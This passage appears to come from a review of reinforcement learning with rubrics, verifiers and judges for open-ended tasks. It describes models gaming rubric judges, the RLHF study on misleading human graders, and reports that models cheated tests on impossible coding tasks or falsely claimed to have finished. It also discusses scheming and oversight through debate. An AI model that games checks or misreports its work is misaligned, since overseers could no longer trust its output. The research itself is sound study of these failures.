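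Researchers have seen the same pattern in other models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult prompts from HealthBench. The scores from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, rose steadily to as high as 72 per cent. The scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, peaked at 31.2 per cent after 240 steps and fell to about 28 per cent by step 600. Both judges applied the same physicians' criteria to the same responses, so a HealthBench score means little unless the reader knows which model assigned it.

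A judge that is always too generous could explain the gap between the two scores, but not why one rose while the other fell. Yang and colleagues think generic criteria are part of the cause. Many rubrics include "well-organised", so a model can learn to earn those points by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains.

They propose leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick raises the reward every time. All attempts at the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. If two criteria are nearly identical and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, both are removed only 25 per cent of the time, so the researchers also tried removing similar criteria together.

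Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with all the criteria, and the peaks were only slightly higher. A developer could do about as well by stopping training at the peak, but would need a better judge to find it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much to run as GPT-4o-mini.

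Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that takes less computation. They have the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. While the model is learning what the rubric asks for, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying how models discover a judge's weaknesses. Researchers can plant known biases in the judge and see when the model starts exploiting them during training.

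### What the rubric leaves out

A better judge fixes only part of the problem, because a response can really satisfy a rubric and still be worse. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's responses before and after training with the stronger judge. The three panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but they preferred the version from before training on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without a rubric.

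On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise. They had become much longer and contained more false claims.

To explain this, the researchers sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Criteria that test whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content carried only 8.6 per cent. Training raised the share of the first group that the model met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of the second group fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

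This imbalance arises because an author can list five facts that a reply about isotretinoin should mention, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might say. HealthBench's physicians did somewhat better, putting 22.5 per cent of the weight on things a reply should not say. The short acne rubric above puts 25 per cent there, but all of it is on a single false statement that a competent model is unlikely to make.

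Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they didn't retrain a model with the weights rebalanced. They also relied on models rather than people to judge overall quality. But model judges usually favour longer responses, and here they preferred the shorter ones, so that bias can't explain the result.

### Judges that prefer machine writing

Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists several biases in model judges besides a preference for long responses. A judge may prefer whichever response comes first in its prompt, or responses that it wrote itself, and it struggles to grade answers to problems that it can't solve. Developers can deal with the order bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders, but preferences that models share are harder to remove.

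In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and a model judge compared reviews of scientific literature. The experts ranked the human-written reviews first, but the judge rated them 310 for overall usefulness on the Elo scale used in chess, and rated GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. The judge did better at checking whether a review covered the expected papers, which is something a list can capture. Its coverage scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' scores.

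Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found a similar preference in a more controlled test, reported in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from good computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. The two models then compared each replacement with the original, in both orders, and preferred the AI-written section in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a standard rubric generated for each section, the AI version scored higher every time.

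The rubric made things worse because it listed the claims, methods and results that a section should cover. A model's introduction tended to summarise the whole paper, so it met most of the criteria. The human author had used good judgement in deliberately leaving some of that material out, but each omission counted as a failure.

### Learning criteria from good examples

Li and colleagues respond by learning the criteria from expert writing. They start with general instructions for writing rubrics, use those rubrics to score human sections and AI replacements, and show another model the cases in which the AI version scored higher. That model revises the instructions to widen the human sections' lead "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". In a first trial on 13 papers, the human sections went from 4.2 points behind the AI versions to 2.76 points ahead on papers held back for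 testing. The revised rubrics rewarded economy and careful selection, which the original ones had effectively penalised.

The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the new rubrics, looked for weaknesses that remained, wrote more rubrics to target them, and trained it again. These are its scores on three successive sets of rubrics, on a scale where the human sections score 10:

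| Stage | Rubrics 1 | Rubrics 2 | Rubrics 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on rubrics 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on rubrics 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After one round of training, the model beat the human authors on the rubrics it had trained on but did much worse than before on the next set. A developer who had only the first set would have seen only improvement. The second round reversed the decline. The 9.6 on the third set is more meaningful than the other scores because the model never trained on that set.

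Such rubrics could detect human authorship instead of quality. One piece of evidence against this is that the humans' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for high-quality papers but only 0.37 for low-quality ones. Another is that the researchers preferred the trained model to the same model before training in blind comparisons, by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 to 1 on story continuations. These tests were very small, however, and did not compare the trained model with the human originals. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Jason Weston, had claimed, based on this work, to have "solved the AI slop problem".

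The other results don't support such a strong claim. On sections of Wikipedia articles, training raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without that training. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to a training judge that was too weak to apply the rubrics well.

The stories also show that even a learned rubric can miss changes in style that a reader would notice. Human authors' sentences averaged 17 words and the untrained model's averaged 13. After training, the model's sentences averaged 27 words, and it used fewer paragraphs. When the researchers added a small program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, paragraphs and punctuation, the average fell to 20 words, but the rubric score was 8.2 with or without the program.

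A rubric therefore captures more than an answer key can, including conditional advice and useful questions, but only the part of good judgement that somebody has put into words. The criteria needn't be written in advance. Meta's researchers found some by studying where their rubrics disagreed with expert writers, and ARGO found some in a reward model's choices. Anything the rubric leaves out depends on the judge, and a model in training will tend to drift in ways that neither the rubric nor the judge covers.

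Learning criteria from examples is harder when the context is missing. Each introduction in Meta's data was written for a particular paper, and the model could read the rest of that paper before writing its own version. Expert answers to "Is coffee good for you?" are easy to find, but most were written for the general public. Criteria learned from them would probably reward a good general answer, and would include blood pressure only if enough experts mentioned it.

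## Can an open-ended task be converted into one with a checkable answer?

Several research groups have extended RLVR beyond mathematics and programming by converting open-ended tasks into ones whose answers are already on record, so that a check can set the reward. For example, an essay about pineapple on pizza has no answer key, but a model can instead be asked which of two such essays a teacher preferred. Each conversion changes what "correct" means, so a model may get better at the new task without getting better at the original one.

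### Comparing meanings instead of words

The smallest change is to keep the stored answer and replace the exact-match program with a language model that compares meanings. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with Chinese college examination questions in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, the published version of *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*. The questions were multiple-choice, but the researchers removed the wrong options so that a model had to answer in its own words. One question quotes the ancient philosopher Laozi's claim that people can know the world without leaving home and that the farther they go, the less they know. It asks what this view amounts to, and the reference answer is that it "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding".

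The verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, then outputs 1 for a match or 0 for anything else. Because it assigns a probability to each output, the researchers could also use its confidence as a soft reward:

soft reward = P(1) ÷ [P(0) + P(1)]

If the verifier gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2 for a loose paraphrase, the reward is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, whereas exact matching would give the paraphrase a reward of 0.

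On 500 responses, two large models in this role each agreed with human graders about 93 per cent of the time. Su and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 verdicts from one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, and used it to train another model of the same size. These are that model's scores on new examination questions:

| Reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.0% |
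| Exact match | 24.2% |
| Verifier, 0 or 1 | 27.3% |
| Verifier, soft | 31.2% |

In a separate experiment, increasing the training data from 20,000 to 100,000 questions raised accuracy from 30.8 to 35.0 per cent with the verifier, but lowered it from 26.2 to 16.9 per cent with exact matching. The verifier needed its own training. When an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model graded the answers instead, accuracy fell to 10.9 per cent, probably because the model scored correct answers too low. Soft rewards had no clear advantage over rewards of 0 or 1 on school mathematics.

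Qwen2.5-72B both taught the verifier and graded the test, so some of the gain may come from learning which answers that model accepts. On outside tests, the lead over exact matching was smaller, at 2.3 points for general reasoning and 1.0 for mathematics. The reference answers in the examination data averaged only about four words, so the close agreement with people may not extend to long answers. After this conversion, an answer is correct if it means the same as the reference.

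### Checking for the features of a good example

A longer response can be good even if its meaning differs slightly from that of every stored response. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore check for an ordered series of features taken from a good example, a method they call reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR). Before training, a language model lists the key points of a reference response and picks short keywords for each. It also writes small programs to check style, such as length and formatting. During training, a program does all the scoring, so no model has to judge the responses.

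For each key point, the program finds the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both the response and the reference:

score for a key point = length of the longest shared series ÷ length of the longer keyword list

The content reward is the average over all key points, and the final reward is the average of content and style.

Suppose the Laozi reference gives the keywords "denies", "decisive role", "practice" and "understanding", in that order. The response "Laozi denies that understanding depends on practice" contains three of them, but at most two are in the right order, so it scores 2/4 = 0.5. "Laozi never denies the decisive role of practice in understanding" scores 1, although it says the opposite of the reference. Real references are longer, so such errors are less likely to decide the whole reward, and using three references per prompt allows for some variety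 in wording, but the program still checks only the words, not the claims they make.

It works better than this example might suggest. Jiang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 prompts and averaged its scores on five tests of open-ended responses:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 |
| Rubrics applied by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 |
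| Imitating 100,000 references | 30.5 |
| Keyword and style checks | 31.1 |

The comparison with random rewards rules out the possibility that almost any reward would have produced the gain. The paper describes the method's lead over imitation training with ten times the data as substantial, but it is only 0.6 points here and was 1.3 for a larger model. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the references, so a response counts as correct if it shares the vocabulary and layout of GPT-4o-mini's response. The method's clearest advantage is that scoring added less than 1 per cent to the computation that random rewards required.

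### Rewarding reasoning that makes the reference likely

Training can use a reference answer without checking the model's own answer. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the model write out its reasoning, then measure the probability it assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning. Their method, JEPO, treats the reasoning as a latent variable, meaning something that helps produce the answer but that the dataset doesn't record.

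The aim is to make the reference answer as probable as possible, averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. Calculating the slope of this quantity from a few samples gives biased results, so JEPO raises a lower bound instead:

log P(reference | question) ≥ average of log P(reference | question, reasoning)

The left side averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm, while the right side takes the logarithm for each piece of reasoning and then averages. By Jensen's inequality (the J in the method's name), the right side can never be larger than the left. Raising the right side therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for the left side.

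Suppose a model is equally likely to reason in two ways, and gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The average probability is 0.5, so the left side is log 0.5 = −0.69. The right side, the lower bound, is the average of log 0.9 and log 0.1, or −1.20. Tang and colleagues narrow the gap by averaging the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm. With two samples this bound rises to −0.95, and with more it approaches −0.69.

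The update has two parts. The first makes more helpful reasoning more probable, much as GRPO would if the reward were the log probability of the reference. The second is ordinary imitation, which makes the reference more probable after the reasoning the model wrote.

On mathematics problems with short answers, JEPO did about as well on new questions as training with a program that checks answers. On a harder set, at least 40 per cent of the answers were ones the program couldn't check. There, JEPO improved more slowly when scored by the program alone, but came out slightly ahead when a model judge could also accept answers. Training with the program alone still improved performance on the questions the program couldn't check, so the missing checks mattered less than one might expect.

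The evidence is weakest for long proofs, which are the best reason to want such a method. Training with JEPO raised the probability the model gave to reference proofs more than imitation alone did, but nobody graded the proofs the model wrote. Reasoning that leads to a different valid proof may make the reference proof less likely, and JEPO would then discourage that reasoning. Tang and colleagues accept that a good verifier, where one exists, has an advantage because it recognises many forms of the same answer.

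When reference answers conflict, the logarithm has the same effect as in the objective Arora and colleagues used. In the driving example, JEPO's bound is highest when the model answers "right" 70 per cent of the time and "left" 30 per cent. The bound still favours these answers over a reply that names both cases, because that reply is never the reference.

### Choosing the better of two responses

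Some tasks have no reference answer, but someone has already compared pairs of responses to them. *Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns each pair into a multiple-choice question. The model receives a request and two responses in random order, reasons about them, and picks A or B. It gets a reward of 1 for picking the response labelled better and 0 for picking the other.

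The model practises judging responses in the hope that it will also write better ones. Zhang and colleagues mixed these multiple-choice questions with an equal amount of ordinary training, in which the model wrote responses and a reward model scored them. They note that training on multiple-choice questions alone tends to make responses much shorter.

A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 38.69 over eight tests of writing, conversation and following instructions after training with both a reward model and multiple-choice questions, compared with 36.28 after training with the reward model alone and 32.70 before training. Adding the multiple-choice questions therefore accounts for 2.41 points of the 5.99-point gain. Half of the 5.99 points came from one test, AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 15.54 to 39.41. The average is hard to interpret because a language model judges that test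 and some of the other tests use quite different scales.

A revised version of the paper tests whether the labelled pairs would have helped as much without the conversion. Training on the pairs directly with a standard method, which makes each preferred response more probable and each rejected one less so, raised the average on seven tests from 32.66 to only 33.77. The multiple-choice method raised it to 40.76. This comparison overstates the benefit of the conversion, because the model that reached 40.76 was also trained with a reward model, and that training reached 37.47 without any multiple-choice questions. For a model that doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, the questions added only half a point.

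The "better" labels came from three existing preference datasets. A program can check with certainty whether the model picked the response labelled "better", but the label is still the opinion of a person or a model. This conversion can therefore make the reward more exact without making the original judgement more reliable.

### A game with a known answer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, try to do without references and labels by having the training program create the fact to be checked. Their method, SpyRL, is based on the party game Who Is the Spy? Five copies of a model each summarise a government report. Four, the civilians, get the whole report, while the spy gets it with one continuous 20 per cent stretch blanked out. All five then read the summaries and vote on which copy was the spy. The program chose the spy at random, so it can check each vote against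 that choice.

A copy gets a reward of 1 for a correct vote, and its reward for writing depends on how many votes its summary attracts. The spy loses reward if it draws more votes than the average civilian, and the civilians share the amount it loses. A civilian also loses reward if it draws more votes than the other civilians.

Suppose the spy gets three votes, one civilian gets two and the other three civilians get none. The civilians' average is 0.5, so with both strengths in the formula set to 1, the spy's reward is −(3 − 0.5) = −2.5. Each civilian gets a quarter of the spy's loss, or +0.625. The civilian with two votes then loses 1.5, ending at −0.875, while the other three gain 0.5 each, ending at +1.125. The five rewards add up to zero. Training alternates between voting and writing, and compares each writing reward with the usual reward for that role, so that a copy isn't penalized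 just for being the spy.

The researchers ran the same game with stories, and with mathematics problems that the copies had to invent and solve. They then compared a trained 8-billion-parameter model with its untrained version. The trained model won 75.4 per cent of comparisons on five sets of summaries and 77.3 per cent on two sets of story and writing prompts. GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders. The untrained model scored about 52 per cent against itself, so the order of the responses had little effect.

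People liked the results too, which matters because GPT-4o might share the usual preference of model judges for certain kinds of machine writing. Ten doctoral students ranked responses to 400 writing prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They placed a smaller SpyRL model above its untrained version 80 per cent of the time on one set of prompts and 85 per cent on the other. Only one student ranked the responses to each prompt, so we can't tell how often people would agree with each other. SpyRL did about as well as a model trained with GPT-4o applying rubrics, winning 48 to 49 per cent of their comparisons, but the rubric judge cost around $900.

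The claim that SpyRL makes quality verifiable is weaker. The program can verify the votes, but the reward for writing is the number of votes, which are the opinions of model judges. The paper's outline of the algorithm labels this reward "non-verifiable". The voting instructions for stories also list signs of a spy that read much like a rubric, including weak structure, clichés and a lack of deeper meaning. Beyond a rubric, SpyRL adds a way to keep training the judges against a known fact. This seems to help, because when the researchers stopped training the judges, the model's score on a mathematics test rose only from 68.2 to 72.3 per cent, compared with 79.5 in the full game.

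A vote is therefore correct if it goes to the copy with less information, and a summary is good if it doesn't read as though its writer was missing something.

### The context inside the check

The Laozi question shows how each of these checks can make the reward depend on context that the question leaves out. Chinese universities teach Marxist philosophy, which holds that practice is the source and test of knowledge, so an exam on it might well treat Laozi's remark as a mistake. An answer about finding wisdom through stillness would probably serve a student on a course about Taoism better. The question doesn't name the course, and the conversion removed the original options, which may have shown candidates what sort of answer the examiner wanted.

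All three methods score the answer about stillness poorly when they compare it with a stored reference answer. It means something different from the reference and shares few of its keywords, and the reasoning that leads to it makes the reference less probable. Improving the verifier wouldn't help, because a better one would only reject the answer more reliably.

If the two answers form a labelled pair, the reward depends on which course the labeller had in mind. Randomising the order of the answers prevents the model from learning to favour A or B, but not from learning to favour the point of view assumed in the examination.

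The game uses neither a reference nor a label, but it can only expose information that some players have and others lack. The name of the course is missing from every player's prompt. If four copies give the Marxist reading and one writes about stillness, the one that differs may attract votes, because according to the voting instructions for stories, players who saw the prompt tend to converge. The reward then reflects whatever context the model assumes by default. A copy that asks "Which course is this for?" could do even worse, because it looks like a player who is missing information. Answers that cover several cases may also look suspicious, since the instructions suggest that a spy can write something more general.

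### What carries over

The best reply to this objection is that a training task can be useful without matching the final task. Wang and colleagues compare their game to training a model to fill in blanked-out words. Predicting these words teaches the model a great deal about language, even though nobody needs the words themselves. Similarly, a summary that omits a fifth of a report is worse for almost every reader, so learning to avoid such gaps should help whoever asks for a summary.

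The evidence supports a limited version of this reply. Without further training, a model that had played the game with summaries beat its untrained version at creative writing in 59.1 per cent of comparisons. The model trained on stories won an average of about 54 per cent of comparisons on summaries, only slightly more than the 51.7 per cent the untrained model scored against itself. The mathematics game made both kinds of writing worse, with win rates of 40.9 per cent for creative writing and about 44 per cent for summaries. So the skill carries over between tasks that need similar qualities, such as completeness and coherence, but the training may worsen performance on other tasks.

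None of these experiments kept a question the same while changing who was asking, so they can't show whether a model learned to adapt its answer. A model could become a much better writer and still give a student of Taoism the Marxist reading of Laozi, just in a more persuasive form.

Adding the course to the prompt would fix the reference and the label for this question, provided that somebody noticed it was missing. A game could go further, because the general recipe in *From RLVR to RLSVR* allows the hidden fact to be the condition under which a response was written. A developer could tell each copy of the model about a different course, and reward it if the other copies could identify the course from its answer. The program would have a record of every course, so it could check the guesses exactly, and a model that ignored context would earn little. But the game would reward making the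 context recognisable rather than getting the answer right, so a copy could earn the reward by opening with "As Marxists have long argued" and following that with nonsense.

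## Can good judgement be trained where human graders are unreliable?

Answer keys, rubrics and human ratings all require someone who can recognise a good answer, or who at least knows what a good answer depends on. A student of Taoism, for example, would notice if a model gave a Marxist reading of Laozi, and a physician would notice if advice about acne drugs left out pregnancy. For some tasks, developers may not be able to find such a person.

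### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute arrange research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria but may still be easy to grade. For example, nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though few people could define exactly what makes something look like one.

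A *hard-to-supervise task* is a fuzzy task on which human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Deciding what a set of experiments implies is often like this. Adding graders reduces random mistakes but not systematic ones. If five graders are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70 per cent of the time, and training teaches the model to make the errors they overlook.

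A task can be hard for one grader and easy for another. Most people can't tell whether advice about isotretinoin is safe, but a dermatologist can. Even an ordinary question can therefore be hard to supervise if the graders lack context. If none of them know that coffee may be a problem for someone with high blood pressure, they will all approve an answer that leaves this out.

Bowkis and colleagues count writing as easy to supervise because people can give reliable feedback on it. That may be true of people, but model judges preferred machine-written sections of scientific papers to the good originals. A task may therefore be much harder to supervise with the graders that a developer can afford to use millions of times than with people.

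### The Institute's argument

The paper is about using AI to do alignment research. It assumes that the AI researchers aren't *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Even so, it argues, their work could convince everyone that a dangerous new model is safe. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before deploying a new model, developers need an overall safety assessment, which is a well-calibrated estimate of the chance that the model is scheming.
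2. Making that estimate involves hard-to-supervise tasks. Researchers must judge what indirect tests reveal about the model, and combine evidence whose errors may be related.
3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or AI systems do it.
4. The errors will probably be harder to notice when AI systems do the research.
5. Developers can't safely deploy the model to see whether the assessment was right, so trial and error won't correct the mistakes in time.
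6. AI researchers therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and training them on human approval won't ensure that they do.

The history of science gives some support to the third step. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually changed their minds. Physicists corrected this mistake because they could test their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where firm tests are harder to find.

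For the fourth step, they argue that training on approval removes only the errors that graders catch. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI system testing another model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to that model that it is being tested. AI systems may also produce more research than people can review carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow.

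Current models do misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of samples. But the developers caught this behaviour because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't show that people fail to notice it.

The fifth step describes outcomes that are too dangerous to observe. A developer could in principle score a safety assessment as a forecast, but the forecasts that matter most would give no usable reward. If the assessment is that the model is dangerous and the developer keeps it switched off, the forecast can't be scored. If the assessment is wrongly that the model is safe, the developer learns of the mistake from the harm that the assessment was supposed to prevent.

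### Ten papers with one shared assumption

Combining related evidence is the clearest example of a task that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. An example with made-up numbers shows how much that shared theory can matter.

Suppose a developer initially thinks the model is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports a different test, and the model passes all ten. An honest model always passes. If the theory is right, a scheming model passes each test half the time, independently of the others. If the theory is wrong, the tests measure the wrong thing and a scheming model always passes too. The theory has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong.

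A scheming model then has this chance of passing any one test:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

Somebody who treats the ten results as independent will multiply this figure by itself ten times and get about 0.006. Since an honest model would certainly have passed, the estimated chance that the model is scheming is 0.006 ÷ (1 + 0.006), or about 0.6 per cent. But the theory is either right for all ten tests or wrong for all ten, so the correct calculation is

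0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201

The chance that the model is scheming is therefore 0.201 ÷ (1 + 0.201), or about 17 per cent. Ten more papers of the same kind would lower the mistaken estimate to 0.004 per cent but leave the correct one at about 17 per cent.

Each paper may be right about its own test, so a grader who checks the papers one by one may find nothing to correct. The correct estimate also depends almost entirely on the 20 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, a figure nobody can look up. If that chance were only 5 per cent, the correct estimate would be about 5 per cent. Real evidence is messier, since papers can share some assumptions and not others, and the researchers may not know which.

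### Does training on approval produce persuasive mistakes?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test with human graders. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

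For the questions, the researchers trained the model with a reward model based either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that students usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
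|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The student graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the student grader wrote.

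Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this study but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training, the code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. It also never gave the reward model the passage. When Fluri and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

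They then repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model that had room for the whole passage. They also gave the passage to the reward model and let the newer model reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50 in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but removed the text that had been missing from the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result also seems to have depended on the older model or other details of the set-up.

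In their re-examination, Fluri and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, the other experiment with questions, or the one with programs. They found that the original code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the answers' length, which may have encouraged programs that were hard to read. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human graders often have to judge without all the facts, but their paper doesn't mention this.

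People accepted more wrong answers in the 2024 study, but the study is poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect. It may be better evidence about the effects of missing context. The reward model wasn't given the passage that the right answer depended on, so it could only score how convincing the argument sounded. A developer who trains on "Is coffee good for you?" without recording who asked may accidentally create the same incentive.

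Fluri and colleagues still consider the general risk plausible, and say that optimising for users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products. The evidence is firmer for model judges. For example, long training against a weak rubric judge increasingly produced responses that the judge wrongly credited.

### Rewarding the reasoning

If graders can't judge an answer, they may still be able to judge how the model reached it. Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, made an early case for this in a talk on open-ended questions. His example was "Should I get laser eye surgery or continue wearing my glasses?" Suppose you can consult experts, human or machine, who care only about the score you give them. You may have to wait years to find out whether their advice was good, and even then it could be hard to tell. You also can't check all their reasoning, because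 you consulted them for knowledge you lack.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) distinguishes supervising outcomes, or rewarding whatever turns out well, from supervising process, or rewarding steps that make sense in themselves. For example, astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, even though nobody had launched a telescope like it.

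Another example is deciding whether to take iron supplements. The model would first clarify which supplement and which benefits the person has in mind. It would then search for studies, check whether the participants resembled that person, discard weak studies and summarise the rest. This approach is promising for questions that depend on context, because a grader could reward the model for finding out who the advice is for even if nobody knows what the best advice is.

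Rewarding a model only for its final answer can make its reasoning worse. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes a small model that calls on other agents to find clinical evidence before giving a verdict. Training on the verdict alone raised its accuracy from 0.314 to 0.786, but its score for identifying the right evidence fell from 0.353 to 0.184, and it became less accurate at choosing which agents to call.

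Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether models use the reasoning they write. They cut the reasoning off at successive points and measured how likely the model was to give its original answer. If that probability hardly changes as more of the reasoning is included, the model had largely settled on its answer before writing it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards generally made a 3-billion-parameter model more accurate, but on 19 of 40 tasks it also made the model's answers depend less on its reasoning. The researchers solved much of this problem, without reducing accuracy, by also rewarding reasoning that affected the answer and was clear enough for another model to follow.

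Their result complicates both process supervision and outcome-based training. A grader who rewards sensible-looking steps may be rewarding an explanation that had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. In the iron example, a model could ask about the person's health, write a careful paragraph about the reply and then give everyone the same advice. The developer would also have to check that the advice changes when the reply does.

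Rewarding individual reasoning steps directly has shown some promise outside mathematics. In *FaithMed* (2026), which trains models to use medical evidence, scoring each step separately improved reasoning more consistently than scoring the attempt as a whole. *R2-Write* (2026) rewarded a model for finding and correcting real faults in its drafts. The model's revisions improved and its reasoning became 20 per cent shorter. Both projects evaluated reasoning with criteria much like those used for the rewards, so these gains may partly reflect learning to satisfy the criteria.

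The evidence for supervising individual steps is still strongest where those steps have checkable answers. OpenAI reported in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that a reward model trained on individual steps was more reliable than one trained on outcomes, but said that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that open-ended work often lacks labels for the steps. It is easy to check whether a trial was randomised, but deciding whether its participants were similar enough to the person asking can be as hard to supervise as the original question.

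### Breaking the question up

Stuhlmüller proposed judging such steps by *factored evaluation*, which divides a question a grader can't judge into smaller ones they can. His example was Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. A judge who hasn't read about the project sees two answers, one saying that the design had fundamental problems and the other that it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it.

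The judge asks for the best argument on one side and learns that a television programme built a boat from the material. The next questions are whether this supports building an aircraft carrier, and then whether the programme's makers thought the method would work at full size. Eventually the judge only has to compare two quotations, one of which shows that the makers doubted it, and this comparison helps to answer the larger questions.

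Stuhlmüller presented this as an idea to test, without results. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, and that somebody has to combine the answers. With the ten papers, a grader could easily confirm that the model passed each test. The hard part would be accounting for the theory the papers share, which most existing methods for combining answers don't handle well. Dividing the question would still help if it made somebody ask what the papers have in common.

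### Letting two models argue

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. Each is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge can recognise a wrong answer even without being able to find the right one.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics. One model plays two roles, called Alice and Bob. Alice solves a problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a weaker model judges whether Alice's answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers use the answer key only to measure what the model has learned, not to train it.

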